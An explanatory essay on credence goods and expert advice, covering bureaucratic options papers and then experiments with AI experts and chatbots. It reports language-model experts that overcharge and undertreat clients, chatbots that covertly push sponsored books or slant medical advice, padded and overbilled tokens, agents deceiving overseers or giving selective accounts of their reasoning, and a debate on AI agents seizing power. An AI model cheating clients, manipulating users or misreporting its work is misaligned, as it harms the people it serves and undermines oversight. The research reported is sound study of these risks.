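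In *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, Friedman explains how the bureau in Niskanen's theory gets the legislature to choose the programme the bureau wants. The legislature knows what each programme is worth to it, but only the bureau knows what each costs. The bureau finds the largest programme whose cost is just below its value to the legislature, and exaggerates the cost of every smaller programme. The table gives an example with invented figures, in millions of euros.

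| Programme | Value to the legislature | True cost | Cost the bureau reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 40 | 98 |
| Medium | 150 | 80 | 148 |
| Large | 170 | 165 | 165 |

The legislature would gain most from the medium programme, which is worth 70 more than it costs. But the large one looks best on the reported figures, with a gain of 5 compared with 2 for each of the others. The bureau lied only about the alternatives to the large programme, which it wants, so an auditor who checked only the winning programme would find nothing wrong.

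An early test of the theory, *Budget maximizing governmental agencies* (1981), found that existing research did not support the theory's predictions about how many workers governments hire or about demand for public services. The theory implies that this demand should appear elastic, meaning that the quantity people want changes by a larger percentage than the price.

Interviews with officials produced a very different account from Niskanen's. Page and Jenkins (2005), in *Policy bureaucracy*, interviewed 140 middle-ranking British civil servants who worked on policy. These officials mostly tried to work out what ministers wanted. They looked for clues in speeches, newspapers and parliamentary reports, and asked their superiors for direction at every important stage, because a proposal without support from above would not progress. Many complained that they could not get the minister interested.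 Most also changed jobs every few years, so they had little to gain from a bigger budget for a policy they would soon leave.

In a review of *Policy Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Paul 't Hart (2006) agreed with the general picture, partly because of his own research in Dutch ministries, but thought it too good to be true. He pointed out that the interviews lasted only 20 minutes and that the researchers did not speak to the officials' superiors or to people outside the department. An official who had steered a minister could easily have failed to mention it. Some middle-ranking officials certainly had ideas of their own. Page credits a group of them with starting the work that became the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, including ideas that the Labour Party put in its 2001 manifesto.

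The two views may both be right about different people. Niskanen was describing the heads of bureaux, who represent their organisation and negotiate its budget, while Page and Jenkins interviewed people much lower down. An obedient official may still write a poor options paper. If he includes only what he thinks the minister will like, he may present her own opinion to her as independent advice, much like the worker in Prendergast's theory of "yes men".

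### Getting real alternatives

One remedy is to make officials record the options they rejected. The Green Book, the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, tells them to start with a long list of options and explain how they reduced it to a short one. The short list has to include carrying on as before, so that the minister can see the fallback. These rules make it harder to drop an option unnoticed, provided somebody reads the long list. They may also encourage the pattern Kissinger described, since the short list often puts the preferred option between a less ambitious version and a more ambitious one.

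In 1972, the political scientist Alexander George proposed multiple advocacy, a system in which advisers with different views argue their cases in front of the president. He thought it would work only if the advocates had comparable staff, information and influence, the president took part, and there was time for a proper debate. He also wanted a neutral official to manage the process and strengthen the weaker side where necessary. The theory of competing advisers supports the basic idea, because one adviser may reveal what another would prefer to hide.

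The Afghanistan review met some of George's conditions. Obama took part, and the review held nine sessions over about three months. Biden argued against the military's request, but he needed Cartwright's expertise to turn his objections into a plan. When Cartwright later asked Petraeus what was wrong with the plan, Petraeus refused to discuss it. Gates wanted a recommendation that would not divide the military leadership. Kissinger had warned about this kind of consensus, because a president who rejects the only course his advisers agree on has no worked-out alternative. But he also thought informal meetings hide real choices, because people want to please the president and get on with their colleagues.

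A defence secretary can put a leader's doubts to the generals, but not if he only repeats their view. In 2009, Gordon Brown and his generals disagreed over whether to send about 1,000 more British troops to Afghanistan. According to Prospect's *Inside the Anglo-Saxon war machine*, Brown's last two defence secretaries only repeated what the military said, whereas Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, at least tried to bring the military and political camps in Washington together.

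More contact between politicians and officials may reduce guesswork about what politicians want. In Swedish ministries, which are smaller than British ones, Page found that a politically appointed state secretary met even fairly junior officials every week, so the officials did not have to imagine what their superiors wanted. However, such close supervision could make officials less willing to suggest something the minister would dislike.

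Obama got a new option by asking what his advisers would do without the one they preferred. At a later meeting in the same review, he asked what would happen if Congress refused to pay for the 40,000 troops. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, said he had not worked out the details, but his "Plan B" would be to pull back to the main population centres, train Afghan forces and keep attacking the insurgents' refuges. Cartwright said this was essentially the hybrid plan. Three of Obama's aides thought it sounded plausible, and according to Woodward the military had never offered it as an option.

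## Experiments in which an AI system is the expert or adviser

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, had a language model play the expert in the game that Dulleck and colleagues had run with students. The treatments, costs and rules were the same, but each market lasted a single round, so no expert could build a reputation. The model was Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Erlei had also tried GPT-4o and several Llama models, but they had trouble following the game and often gave nonsensical reasons for their choices.

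About 300 Americans played online as clients of human experts, and about 600 others played as clients of the AI. The second group knew that they faced an AI and that another person would receive its earnings. Around 60 per cent of the people who tried to join the human market did not get past the questions about the rules, so those who remained understood the game unusually well.

### People facing AI experts

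The table compares human experts with the AI when it had only the instructions to go on.

| | No rule | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients who approached a human expert | 66% | 66% | 78% |
| Clients who approached an AI expert | 44% | about 52% | 78% |
| Share of possible income, human experts | 61% | 65% | 84% |
| Share of possible income, AI experts | 37% | 39% | 84% |
| Clients' part of the income, human experts | 70% | 73% | 66% |
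| Clients' part of the income, AI experts | 41% | 56% | 38% |

The income figures include the 1.6 that each client earned by staying out, so a market with no trade would still reach 27 per cent of the possible income.

With no rule, the AI charged everyone 5 and always supplied the small treatment, which was worth 5 to the average client, so clients gained nothing on average from the trade. The 44 per cent of clients who approached the AI would have done better not to, and those who stayed away earned all of the clients' income in that market.

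Under liability, people approached AI and human experts equally often, and the markets did equally well. But the AI charged everyone 8 and kept most of the gain, while most human experts charged honestly.

Erlei tested two more versions of the AI, with records of 300 earlier decisions added to the prompt. The first version's records came from markets among AI agents, and the second's came from markets among people. With no rule, 50 per cent of clients approached the first version and 47 per cent approached the second. Both charged 7 for the small treatment, so their clients lost 2 on average. Under liability, the version with AI records charged only 6, and clients received 69 per cent of the income. The split of the gains therefore depended heavily on which examples the prompt contained.

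Under verifiability, the version with human records posted prices of 4 and 8, which gave it equal markups on the two treatments. Clients approached it as often as they approached human experts. It gave everybody the small treatment, although the big one would have earned it exactly as much. This left clients with 1 on average, whereas an honest expert would have left them with 4 at the same prices. The AI's behaviour therefore contradicts the theory's assumption that an expert who is indifferent between two treatments chooses the right one.

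### An expert with instructions to make money

Erlei instructed the AI experts that their "only objective" was to maximise their own payoff, but gave the human experts no such instruction, so the two groups are not directly comparable. The human experts were free to be kind, and only 15 to 20 per cent of them overcharged, although about 30 per cent planned to cheat at least one of four possible clients. The students in the 2011 experiment overcharged 88 per cent of the time when no rule stopped them, so the gap between people and AI also depends on which people are compared.

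The instruction mattered a lot in separate simulations where AI agents played both roles. Erlei ran 40 markets for each combination of rule and objective.

| Objective in the AI expert's prompt | No rule | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mostly cheats | Mostly cheats | Overcharges |
| Maximise its own payoff | Cheats | Cheats | Overcharges |
| Care only about fairness | Mostly honest | Undertreats half of big problems | Honest |
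| Maximise the total payoff | Mostly honest | Honest | Overcharges |

The first row is the most informative, because the model tended to cheat even without an instruction to make money. The objective in the last row, maximising the total, sounds generous but gives the expert no reason to avoid overcharging, which leaves the total unchanged. Under liability, the model with this objective overcharged 92 per cent of the time.

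The AI agents in the client's role all traded under liability, but without it they never approached an expert. They assumed that every expert was selfish, which protected them from dishonest experts but also kept them from trading with honest ones.

### Letting clients see the objective

In the last part of the study, about 300 human experts could let the AI set their prices and choose their treatments. A large majority did so, and the share was higher when they could choose the AI's objective. The two most popular objectives were maximising the total payoff and maximising the expert's own payoff, while 20 per cent chose fairness. A small majority chose an objective that took some account of the client.

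Erlei then showed the resulting offers to 610 new clients. All of them could see whether an expert had delegated to the AI, but only some could see the AI's objective. These are the results when no rule was in force.

| The AI's objective | Clients who approached an expert | Share of possible income | Client's average income | Expert's average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the expert, visible | 80% | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
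| Chosen by the expert, hidden | 66% | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always the expert's payoff, visible | 56% | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always the expert's payoff, hidden | 70% | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

When experts chose the objective and clients could see it, the market did much better than in the other three cases. Clients moved away from the selfish AI experts, whose share fell from 53 to 11 per cent, and towards those that maximised the total payoff, whose share rose from 20 to 58 per cent. When the objective was hidden, the selfish experts attracted the most clients because their prices were lowest.

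The bottom row shows why experts might prefer secrecy. They earned more from a selfish AI with a hidden objective than from any other arrangement, while its clients earned less than the 1.6 they could have had by staying out. When clients could see that every AI was selfish, fewer of them traded, but they earned more. More than half of them went to a human expert, compared with a fifth when the objective was hidden.

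Under verifiability, the market again did best when experts had chosen the objective and clients could see it. But experts also earned the most in that case, averaging 1.5 compared with 0.9 when they used a selfish AI with a hidden objective, so they no longer gained by hiding it. Under liability, where the market already worked well, showing the objective did not significantly change the income the market produced.

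Two features of the design probably make disclosure look more effective than it would be in an ordinary market. The experts did not know that clients might see their choice of objective, so they had no reason to choose a kind one just to impress them. What clients saw was also always true, whereas in an ordinary market anybody could claim to run a generous AI. Erlei points out that without enforcement, such a claim would not be credible and the market would return to its state before disclosure.

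### Experts who avoid a decision aid

These experts gave up little by delegating, because the computer would have given them the diagnosis anyway. An expert who has to make the diagnosis may worry that using a machine looks unskilled. Erlei and Meub (2024), in *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets*, tested this with 300 people online. In each market, one expert diagnosed correctly 75 per cent of the time and two others only 50 per cent. Clients could not see which expert was more accurate, but they could recognise each expert from round to round.

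After ten rounds, experts in half of the markets could rent an algorithm that raised their accuracy to 90 per cent. Clients could see who rented it and paid 10 coins more for those experts' services. The less skilled experts rented it 73 per cent of the time, but the more skilled ones only 45 per cent.

In the other markets, experts could pay the same fee to raise their own accuracy to 90 per cent, and the two kinds of expert did not differ significantly. The difference also disappeared in a second experiment when experts could use the algorithm for only one round and so had no future reputation to protect. Both results suggest that the skilled experts did not object to algorithms in general. Some of them seem to have avoided using one so that clients would think they did not need it.

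With the algorithm, the share of cases in which the expert made the right diagnosis and acted on it rose from 40 to 53 per cent, but clients' total earnings hardly changed, because they paid for the algorithm and many experts still undertreated them. Less skilled experts who rented the algorithm also tended to switch to the prices that rewarded undertreatment most.

### AI agents on both sides of the market

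Erlei and Meub (2026) gave both roles to GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025. They ran 50 single-round markets for each combination of rule and objective, and 15 markets of 16 rounds for each combination they repeated. In the single-round markets without rules, experts with no stated objective and experts told to maximise their own payoff always planned to supply the small treatment and charge for the big one.

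The client agents responded to prices and appeared to ignore markups. Under verifiability, the experts with no objective charged 4 for the small treatment and 7 for the big one, which are markups of 2 and 1. A client should therefore expect to get the small treatment every time and to keep only 1 on average, yet all the client agents accepted. The payoff-maximising experts charged 5 and 9, a markup of 3 on both, which in theory signals honesty and would leave an honestly treated client with 3. None of the client agents accepted. Refusing happened to protect them, because these experts would have undertreated them too, but the clients could not have known that from the prices.

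In the longer markets, competition brought prices down and most client agents soon traded. The selfish experts and those with no objective kept undertreating nearly every client with a big problem. Many client agents kept returning to the market after losing money there, even though their prompts included their own past choices and earnings. The undertreatment rate among these AI experts was between 97 and 100 per cent, compared with 53 per cent without reputation and 36 per cent with it in the 2011 experiment with human clients, under verifiability and competition.

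Business also became concentrated. An AI expert with any clients typically served about three of the four, compared with one or two in the human markets. Nearly all the agents picked the same cheap offer.

Reputation, introduced by letting client agents recognise individual experts, had mixed effects. Undertreatment by experts with no objective fell from almost 100 to 87 per cent. Reputation made practically no difference to payoff-maximising experts, and experts instructed to be fair overtreated more.

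The effects on income look larger, and they are opposite for the two kinds of expert. When experts were told to maximise their payoff, markets earned $9.75 a round with reputation and about $15 without it. When experts had no objective, markets earned about $20 with reputation and $15 without it. Reputation is unlikely to explain all of this, so the treatment rates are a better guide to its effect. If half of the problems are big and every client gets the small treatment, a market earns about $12 a round even when everybody trades. Payoff-maximising experts gave the small treatment to nearly everyone, so their markets could have reached $15 only if small problems were much more common than big ones in those runs.

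The experts' objectives mattered more than rules or reputation. Experts instructed to maximise the total payoff rarely cheated, and their markets came close to the best possible result. But they sold below cost, and the four experts in a market together lost about $60 over 16 rounds, so a firm could not run such an agent for long without a subsidy.

### Neutral wording and older models

Both studies called the expert "Player A" and the client "Player B". Economists often use neutral labels so that words like "fraud" do not influence people, and Erlei's human players saw the same labels. But the prompts also told the models to find a strategy for playing the game. A language model may treat such a prompt as an exercise in game theory, and act quite differently when somebody describes a rash or a leaking car. Neither study compared the game with a realistic case, so the rates of cheating are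 weak evidence of how often these models would mislead an actual patient or car owner.

The models are also old as of December 2026. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is two years old, GPT-5.1 is one, and newer models are far more capable. Results already differed between these two: in a single round with no rule, Claude's client agents avoided experts that maximised the total payoff, while nearly all of GPT-5.1's approached them, partly because GPT-5.1's experts charged 2 and 6 and Claude's charged 4 and 8. Both models tended to cheat without a stated objective, which makes this tendency less likely to be a quirk of one of them.

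### A chatbot before the doctor's appointment

Chen and colleagues studied real patients who could consult an AI before seeing a doctor. The trial took place in June 2025 at a large public hospital in Sichuan, in south-western China. Consultations there last about nine minutes, and patients book specialists without a family doctor to guide them. The chatbot used a general-purpose language model that a start-up had adapted for health questions. It asked patients to describe their symptoms, explained what might be wrong and reminded them that it could not replace a doctor.

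The researchers first chose 117 of the hospital's 179 doctors at random. When a patient booked one of these doctors online, a computer decided at random whether to send the patient a link to the chatbot. These doctors completed 11,666 visits, about half of them with patients who had access. The remaining doctors completed another 6,010 visits, all with patients who had no access, so the researchers could also check whether the chosen doctors changed how they treated patients without the chatbot.

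Patients used the chatbot before only 17 per cent of the visits for which they had a link. Users were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital. Two thirds of their messages described symptoms and asked what was wrong. The chatbot usually brought up treatment without being asked. Patients mentioned medication in 11 per cent of exchanges, while the chatbot did so in 59 per cent. For diagnostic tests, the figures were 9 and 58 per cent.

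The chatbot's advice on drugs was very different from its advice on tests. The researchers used another language model to sort each mention by whether the chatbot made a recommendation and whether it added a caution.

| Topic | Mentions with a caution | Recommended without any caution |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 90.8% | 3.8% |
| Antibiotics | 87.6% | 7.8% |
| Diagnostic tests | 3.3% | 94.5% |

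Other medication came with a caution in 69.7 per cent of mentions.

Care during the visits changed in line with the advice. Among patients with a link, the share of visits that ended in a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from almost nine in ten. Prescriptions for traditional medicine fell by 2.2 points and those for antibiotics by 1.5. The share of visits with a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from a little under a quarter. Patients spent less on medicines and perhaps more on tests, and their total spending did not change significantly.

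These averages include the many patients who never opened the link. If the link affected only those who used it, the chatbot reduced their chance of a prescription by 27 percentage points and raised their chance of a test by 16. These are very large effects for a short conversation, but they apply to people who chose to use the chatbot and may not hold for others.

The laptop owners who told a repair shop what they thought was wrong gained nothing from it, even when they were right. These patients' information did change what their doctors did, mainly among doctors who said that patients' own research was helpful. The effects were much smaller among doctors who thought patients should strictly follow instructions. Prescriptions of traditional medicine fell most among doctors who had prescribed a lot of it before. The doctors had little money at stake, since neither their salaries nor their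 bonuses depended on drug sales and the hospital sold medicines without a markup. That may have made it easier for them to give way to patients.

Doctors treated their other patients as before, and their prescribing returned to normal as soon as the trial ended. Patients' behaviour may have changed for longer, though the evidence for this is weak. Those who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to have a test when they came back between October and December, but the effect on prescriptions had disappeared.

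In a survey, 84.5 per cent of patients with access intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90 per cent of the others, and slightly fewer were very satisfied with their visit. But only 13 per cent of patients answered, and hospital records show no difference in whether patients bought their medicines or took their tests. Doctors who saw patients with access tended to report clearer descriptions of symptoms and easier conversations, but also patients who were less likely to follow advice.

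### Slanted advice without a commission

Although nobody paid the chatbot to recommend tests, it favoured them, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the legal risks that developers face. A developer may be blamed if a patient falls ill after taking a drug on a chatbot's advice, but it loses nothing if the patient has a needless test, which the patient or the hospital pays for. One aim of OpenAI's published guidelines for its models is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm.

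Two invented examples show how this can distort advice. Suppose a drug brings nine patients in ten a benefit worth €50 and does the tenth €200 of harm. On average it is worth €25 to a patient, who should take it. The developer gains nothing from the nine successes but may have to answer for the one failure, so advising against the drug is safer for the developer. Now suppose a test costs €30 and reveals, in one patient in fifty, something worth €500 to find. The test is worth only €10 on average, less than it costs, so the patient should skip it. The developer does not pay the €30 but might be blamed for a missed case, so recommending the test is safer for the developer. In both cases the developer's safest advice is the opposite of what suits the patient. A ban on commissions would not help, because the developer does not receive one.

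To see whether the slant was limited to one product, the researchers sent patients' opening messages to six widely used models. All six recommended tests far more freely than drugs, and gave no caution in 92 to 99 per cent of their mentions of tests. They differed more on drugs, which they recommended without caution in 10 to 56 per cent of mentions. Chen and colleagues argue that the models would agree more closely if they only reflected the medical evidence, so the caution must come partly from their designers' choices.

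That argument is good evidence of how strong the caution is, but weaker evidence of why it exists. Part of the variation comes from wording, since GPT-4o often wrote that "the doctor may prescribe" something, which the researchers counted as a clean recommendation. The models also all lean toward caution, as one would expect if caution were sensible before a visit. A system that cannot examine the patient has good medical reasons to leave drugs to the doctor and suggest finding out more. Fear of lawsuits and concern for patients lead to much the same advice here, so the trial cannot separate them.

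The trial also cannot show whether patients were better off. Chinese hospitals have long overprescribed antibiotics, so fewer prescriptions may be an improvement. Patients with access to the chatbot were about one percentage point less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but that result is only marginally significant, and they may simply have seen less need to go back. The trial shows that a slant in a chatbot's advice can influence a doctor's decisions even when nobody has paid for the slant.

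### Chatbots with something to sell

Some chatbots now carry advertising. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended adverts to the AI summaries in its desktop search in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026. Within six weeks, the ChatGPT adverts were reportedly earning at a rate of about $100 million a year. Answers that themselves favour an advertiser are more of a problem than adverts beside an answer, and several experiments have tested how well such answers work.

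In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones.

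| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

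The last column gives the share of the books a participant named that really were sponsored, counting zero for anyone who noticed nothing.

Moving sponsored books up the list had little effect, while a chatbot that argued for them nearly tripled their share. The five models did not differ significantly. Warning people that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelling those books, reduced their share by less than six percentage points, which could have been due to chance. A chatbot that hid its purpose was harder to detect but also less persuasive, perhaps because it could not use its strongest arguments.

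The harm to these readers was probably small. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse than the rest, and readers who had been talked into one were as willing to keep it as other readers were to keep theirs. The stakes were also low, since around two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen. People might resist more when choosing a pension or an operation. But a book is an experience good, so a disappointed reader can learn to distrust the shop, whereas someone who buys a pension may not discover a bad choice for decades.

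Sponsorship can also cost the client money directly. *Just Ask for a Table* set out to reproduce an earlier study in which 23 models acted as travel assistants and were gently instructed to favour a sponsored airline. Most of them recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the test on twelve models, a hundred times for each experiment, and found a similar overall rate. It also found a remedy that needs no technical skill. When the user added a request for a table, about thirty tokens long (roughly two dozen words), sponsored recommendations fell sharply in all twelve models.

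A table presumably helps because it puts the prices side by side, so the client can see that one flight costs twice as much as another. It would help less with a credence good, because the owner of the leaking car could ask for a table of repairs and still not know whether the cooler had cracked. Even with flights, the client would depend on the chatbot to list every option, much as a minister depends on the official who writes the options paper.

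### Open and hidden persuasion

Hidden persuasion had a much weaker effect in a field experiment on political views. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single conversation in which it openly tried to change their minds. The hidden persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

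Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems were better at open persuasion than elite debaters, including four world champions. But Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments exaggerate the danger to democracy because they assign people to persuasive conversations, which a chatbot cannot force anyone to have outside an experiment.

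Their result is less reassuring about expert advice, because most people probably say little to a chatbot about any one economic policy, so the hidden arguments had few chances to work, whereas a client who asks about her symptoms or savings raises the subject herself and wants a recommendation. In the bookshop experiment, where everyone had come to choose a book, the chatbot that hid its purpose still raised the share of sponsored books from 22 to 41 per cent.

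Warnings have worked better against political persuasion than the labels did in the bookshop. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes two studies with 3,208 people. Before talking to a chatbot, some of them read a short general notice that its operators can instruct it to persuade and that its information may be selective, and this made them less susceptible. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a more specific warning, a card that revealed the chatbot's intention and showed its instructions word for word. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy questions in the study, while a simple label did little. The researchers had picked questions on which AI had been especially persuasive before, so the card might make less difference on others.

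Showing people the actual instructions is similar to letting clients see the AI expert's objective, as Erlei did, and both helped. It may also avoid a problem that Cain and co-authors found with human advisers, who exaggerated more after disclosing a conflict of interest. A chatbot with fixed instructions does not react this way unless its operator rewrites them. But the card can reveal only what the instructions contain. A patient in Sichuan who read the chatbot's instructions might have found nothing about favouring tests, because the other six models favoured tests without being instructed to.

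## Whether the results carry over to highly capable AI agents

A mechanic knows more than his client about her car, but she may know more than he does about most other things. A highly capable AI agent could know more than its client about nearly everything, including ways to solve her problem that she has never heard of. In 2019 and 2020, economists and AI researchers argued about whether the economic theory of agents still applies in that case.

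### The dispute over agency rents

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, use the example of a gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard the miner works to explain the basic problem. In a simpler version with invented figures, hard work costs the miner €30 and raises the chance of finding gold from one in three to two in three. The owner pays the miner a bonus if he finds gold. The bonus must be at least €90 to make hard work worthwhile, because hard work raises the miner's average earnings by only a third of the bonus. With a €90 bonus, he earns €60 on average for work that costs him €30. The other €30 is an agency rent, the extra gain an agent keeps because the principal cannot see all that it knows and does.

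The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as a company's profit, at the expense of what people really want. Some systems would also seek influence, and people would gradually lose control over the direction of society. The economist Robin Hanson took this to mean that AI agents would extract enormous rents. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), he replied that nothing in the theory supports this, because its agents already reason perfectly and their rents are usually modest. The miner above, for example, keeps only €30.

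According to Hanson, agency problems grow when more is hidden, results are noisier, agents are hard to replace and agents can easily coordinate. He knew of no finding that they grow with the agent's intelligence. If agents do twice as much for their clients, he expected rents and losses to roughly double too, which would leave the clients better off. He suspected that even a twelve-year-old king gains from cleverer advisers.

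Christiano answered that the theory also assumes a perfectly clever principal. He argued that a principal who cannot follow the agent's reasoning is in much the same position as one who lacks the agent's information, and that this does raise rents. Hanson disagreed, saying that only particular kinds of missing information raise rents, such as how able the agent is and how hard it tries. He added that the few models with a limited principal and a perfectly rational agent do not show huge rents, and he asked for a concrete model that did.

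But Christiano also said that he had not predicted unusually large rents, and that he was concerned about what AI systems might later do with ordinary ones. Both men thought that an AI would grow rich only through such rents, since its owners would otherwise take what it earned. Christiano compared the result to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer unless it ends in conflict. The young king loses when the king next door gets cleverer advisers, because he then has to leave more and more decisions to his own advisers to keep up. Theory can be used to estimate how much an agent keeps from each task, but not to predict whether it will spend the money on a war.

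Another AI researcher, Stuart Armstrong, objected that the theory assumes enforceable contracts. The miner in the example can be lazy, but he cannot seize the mine. Some royal advisers, however, have deposed the rulers they served. Richard III deposed the young Edward V of England while serving as his protector, and the chief administrator of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, removed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days. Hanson replied that a few such cases do not show that cleverer agents are worse on average. His reply is fair, since advisers have also deposed plenty of adults, and it would be more useful to compare how often child and adult rulers were deposed. Armstrong's main point still stands, but it depends on whether courts and police remain stronger than the agent, which cannot be determined from a model of bonuses.

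In 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the theory and consulted several economists who work on it. They concluded that it neither supports nor refutes Christiano's view. Its results are brittle, since a small change in the assumptions can completely change the best contract, and they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Hanson thought brittleness was a stock complaint that could be made against any theory in any field. He also said that he had never offered the theory as strong evidence against high rents, but had only put the burden of argument on those who think AI is radically different.

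Carlier and Davidson were less worried than Armstrong about contracts. They reasoned that if people could not enforce contracts with AI agents, they would notice and stop using them. This seems optimistic for credence goods, because buyers often don't find out that an expert has cheated them and so return to the same expert.

### Actions the principal has not thought of

Suppose the miner can buy a lump of fake gold for €5 and the owner has never heard of fake gold. He now earns €85 for certain by planting it, instead of €30 after costs by working hard, and the owner pays €90 for something worthless. Her contract would have been the best one available if fake gold didn't exist, but because it does, the contract rewards him for cheating her.

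Economists call this unawareness. In an ordinary agency model, the principal does not see what the agent does but knows everything it could do. Carlier and Davidson asked the economist Daniel Garrett about a similar case, in which the principal rewards an AI for reducing carbon dioxide and has not thought of a chemical reaction that would reduce it but kill everybody. Garrett said that such a model would be easy to write down, and that economists may have paid it little attention because the conclusion follows directly from the assumption. He warned against reading the theory as proof that such outcomes cannot happen.

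Hanson was not persuaded. He argued that real employers are unaware of many things their employees could do, so if unawareness mattered much, models that leave it out would explain real agency problems badly and somebody would have improved them. Supply and demand is also a simple model with obvious conclusions, and it is still useful. Carlier and Davidson accepted that an AI catastrophe of this kind would require far more unawareness than is found in ordinary life, and that this counts somewhat against the scenario. But they thought such unawareness would follow naturally if a very large gap in intelligence opened suddenly.

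The fake gold suggests one way intelligence could matter even if Hanson is right about everything else. A cleverer miner is more likely to think of an action the owner has not allowed for, though he earns no larger rent from the actions she has allowed for. Unforeseen actions also affect the theory of credence goods, because a client who does not know that a treatment exists cannot work out from the posted prices whether an expert will use it. Equal markups on the treatments she has heard of will not protect her.

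### Testing the conditions for honest service

The dispute is about agents in general, but theory makes more specific predictions for credence goods. Suppose an AI agent finds a fault in a company's program, and either a small patch or a full rewrite of one component will fix it.

| What is missing | What theory predicts |
|---|---|
| The client cannot check the work | The agent makes a patch and bills for a rewrite |
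| The client cannot check the need | It rewrites the component when a patch would do, if a rewrite pays more |
| Nobody is liable for failure | It makes a patch when the program needs a rewrite, if that pays more |
| Reputations do not form | It cheats regular clients as readily as new ones |
| Second opinions are not independent | A wrong diagnosis survives being checked |

These predictions assume that the agent, or the company behind it, gains from the larger profit. An AI model has no bank account, so for now the company is the more obvious beneficiary.

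### Hidden tokens and padded answers

Providers of AI models usually charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and clients pay for this reasoning without seeing it. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 25 to 46 hidden tokens for every visible one in four OpenAI models. One of them, o3, cost $40 per million tokens at the time, so a 500-token answer cost 2 cents and the reasoning behind it cost about 50 cents.

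A provider that overstated the length of the hidden reasoning by a fifth would earn another 10 cents, and the client could hardly tell. When Sun and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict the length of one model's reasoning, fewer than 30 per cent of the predictions came within 25 per cent of the true length. Overcharging would therefore be easy, but these figures are not evidence that any provider does it.

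Visible text leaves some room for overcharging too. A model can produce the word "Damascus" as two tokens or as four, and the client sees the same word either way. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that splits tokens further while keeping the result plausible, even to a client who can see how likely each token was. The largest overcharge they highlight was 11.2 per cent, with a small model set to give unusually varied answers. With a stricter setting, it was 0.28 per cent. They propose charging by the character, which a client can count for herself, and prove that no other way of adding up prices removes the reason to misreport.

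Charging by the character would stop overcharging but not overtreatment, because a provider that bills honestly still earns more when the model writes more. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used hidden instructions and similar methods to make four models write over ten times as much, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on average. They also audited 15 commercial services and flagged 7 for behaviour that looked like deliberate padding. In tests on models they controlled, the audit raised a false alarm less than 2 per cent of the time.

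The seven services may not all have been dishonest. The audit counts any undisclosed instruction that lengthens answers, including one that a provider added because it believed thorough answers are better. Patients similarly have difficulty telling whether a doctor who orders many tests is dishonest or just thorough.

Flat fees reverse the incentive, because a provider that charges a monthly subscription earns more when its model does less work. Sun and colleagues warn that providers could quietly substitute a cheaper model. Patients make the same complaint about American health maintenance organisations. Charging the same markup on every answer would remove both incentives. For example, if a short answer costs the provider 1 cent and a long one costs 10, it could charge 3 cents and 12, earning 2 cents either way. However, clients would have to know the provider's costs.

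An agent's other work should be easier to check than a mechanic's, because a computer can record every file the agent opens and every command it runs. But Rauba and colleagues list three things that stay hidden from the client. The agent has read material that the client has not, nobody can easily interpret the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour, and the agent often reveals its reasoning selectively or not at all. It may explain its actions only afterwards and leave out the real reason. They also cite experiments in which models deceived their overseers or withheld information from them. A client should therefore trust the record over the agent's account, but a record of several days' work may be too long for anyone to read.

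### Why it does not help to ask clients what they want

Much research on AI safety tries to teach systems what people want. That helps when an agent doesn't know the client's wishes, as when it books her a holiday. The owner of a leaking car, by contrast, wants it to work for as little money as possible, and every mechanic already knows this. She doesn't know whether the cooler has cracked, so the mechanic can't find out by asking her.

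The students who played experts in the laboratory also knew exactly how much a solved problem was worth to the client, but many still undertreated her.

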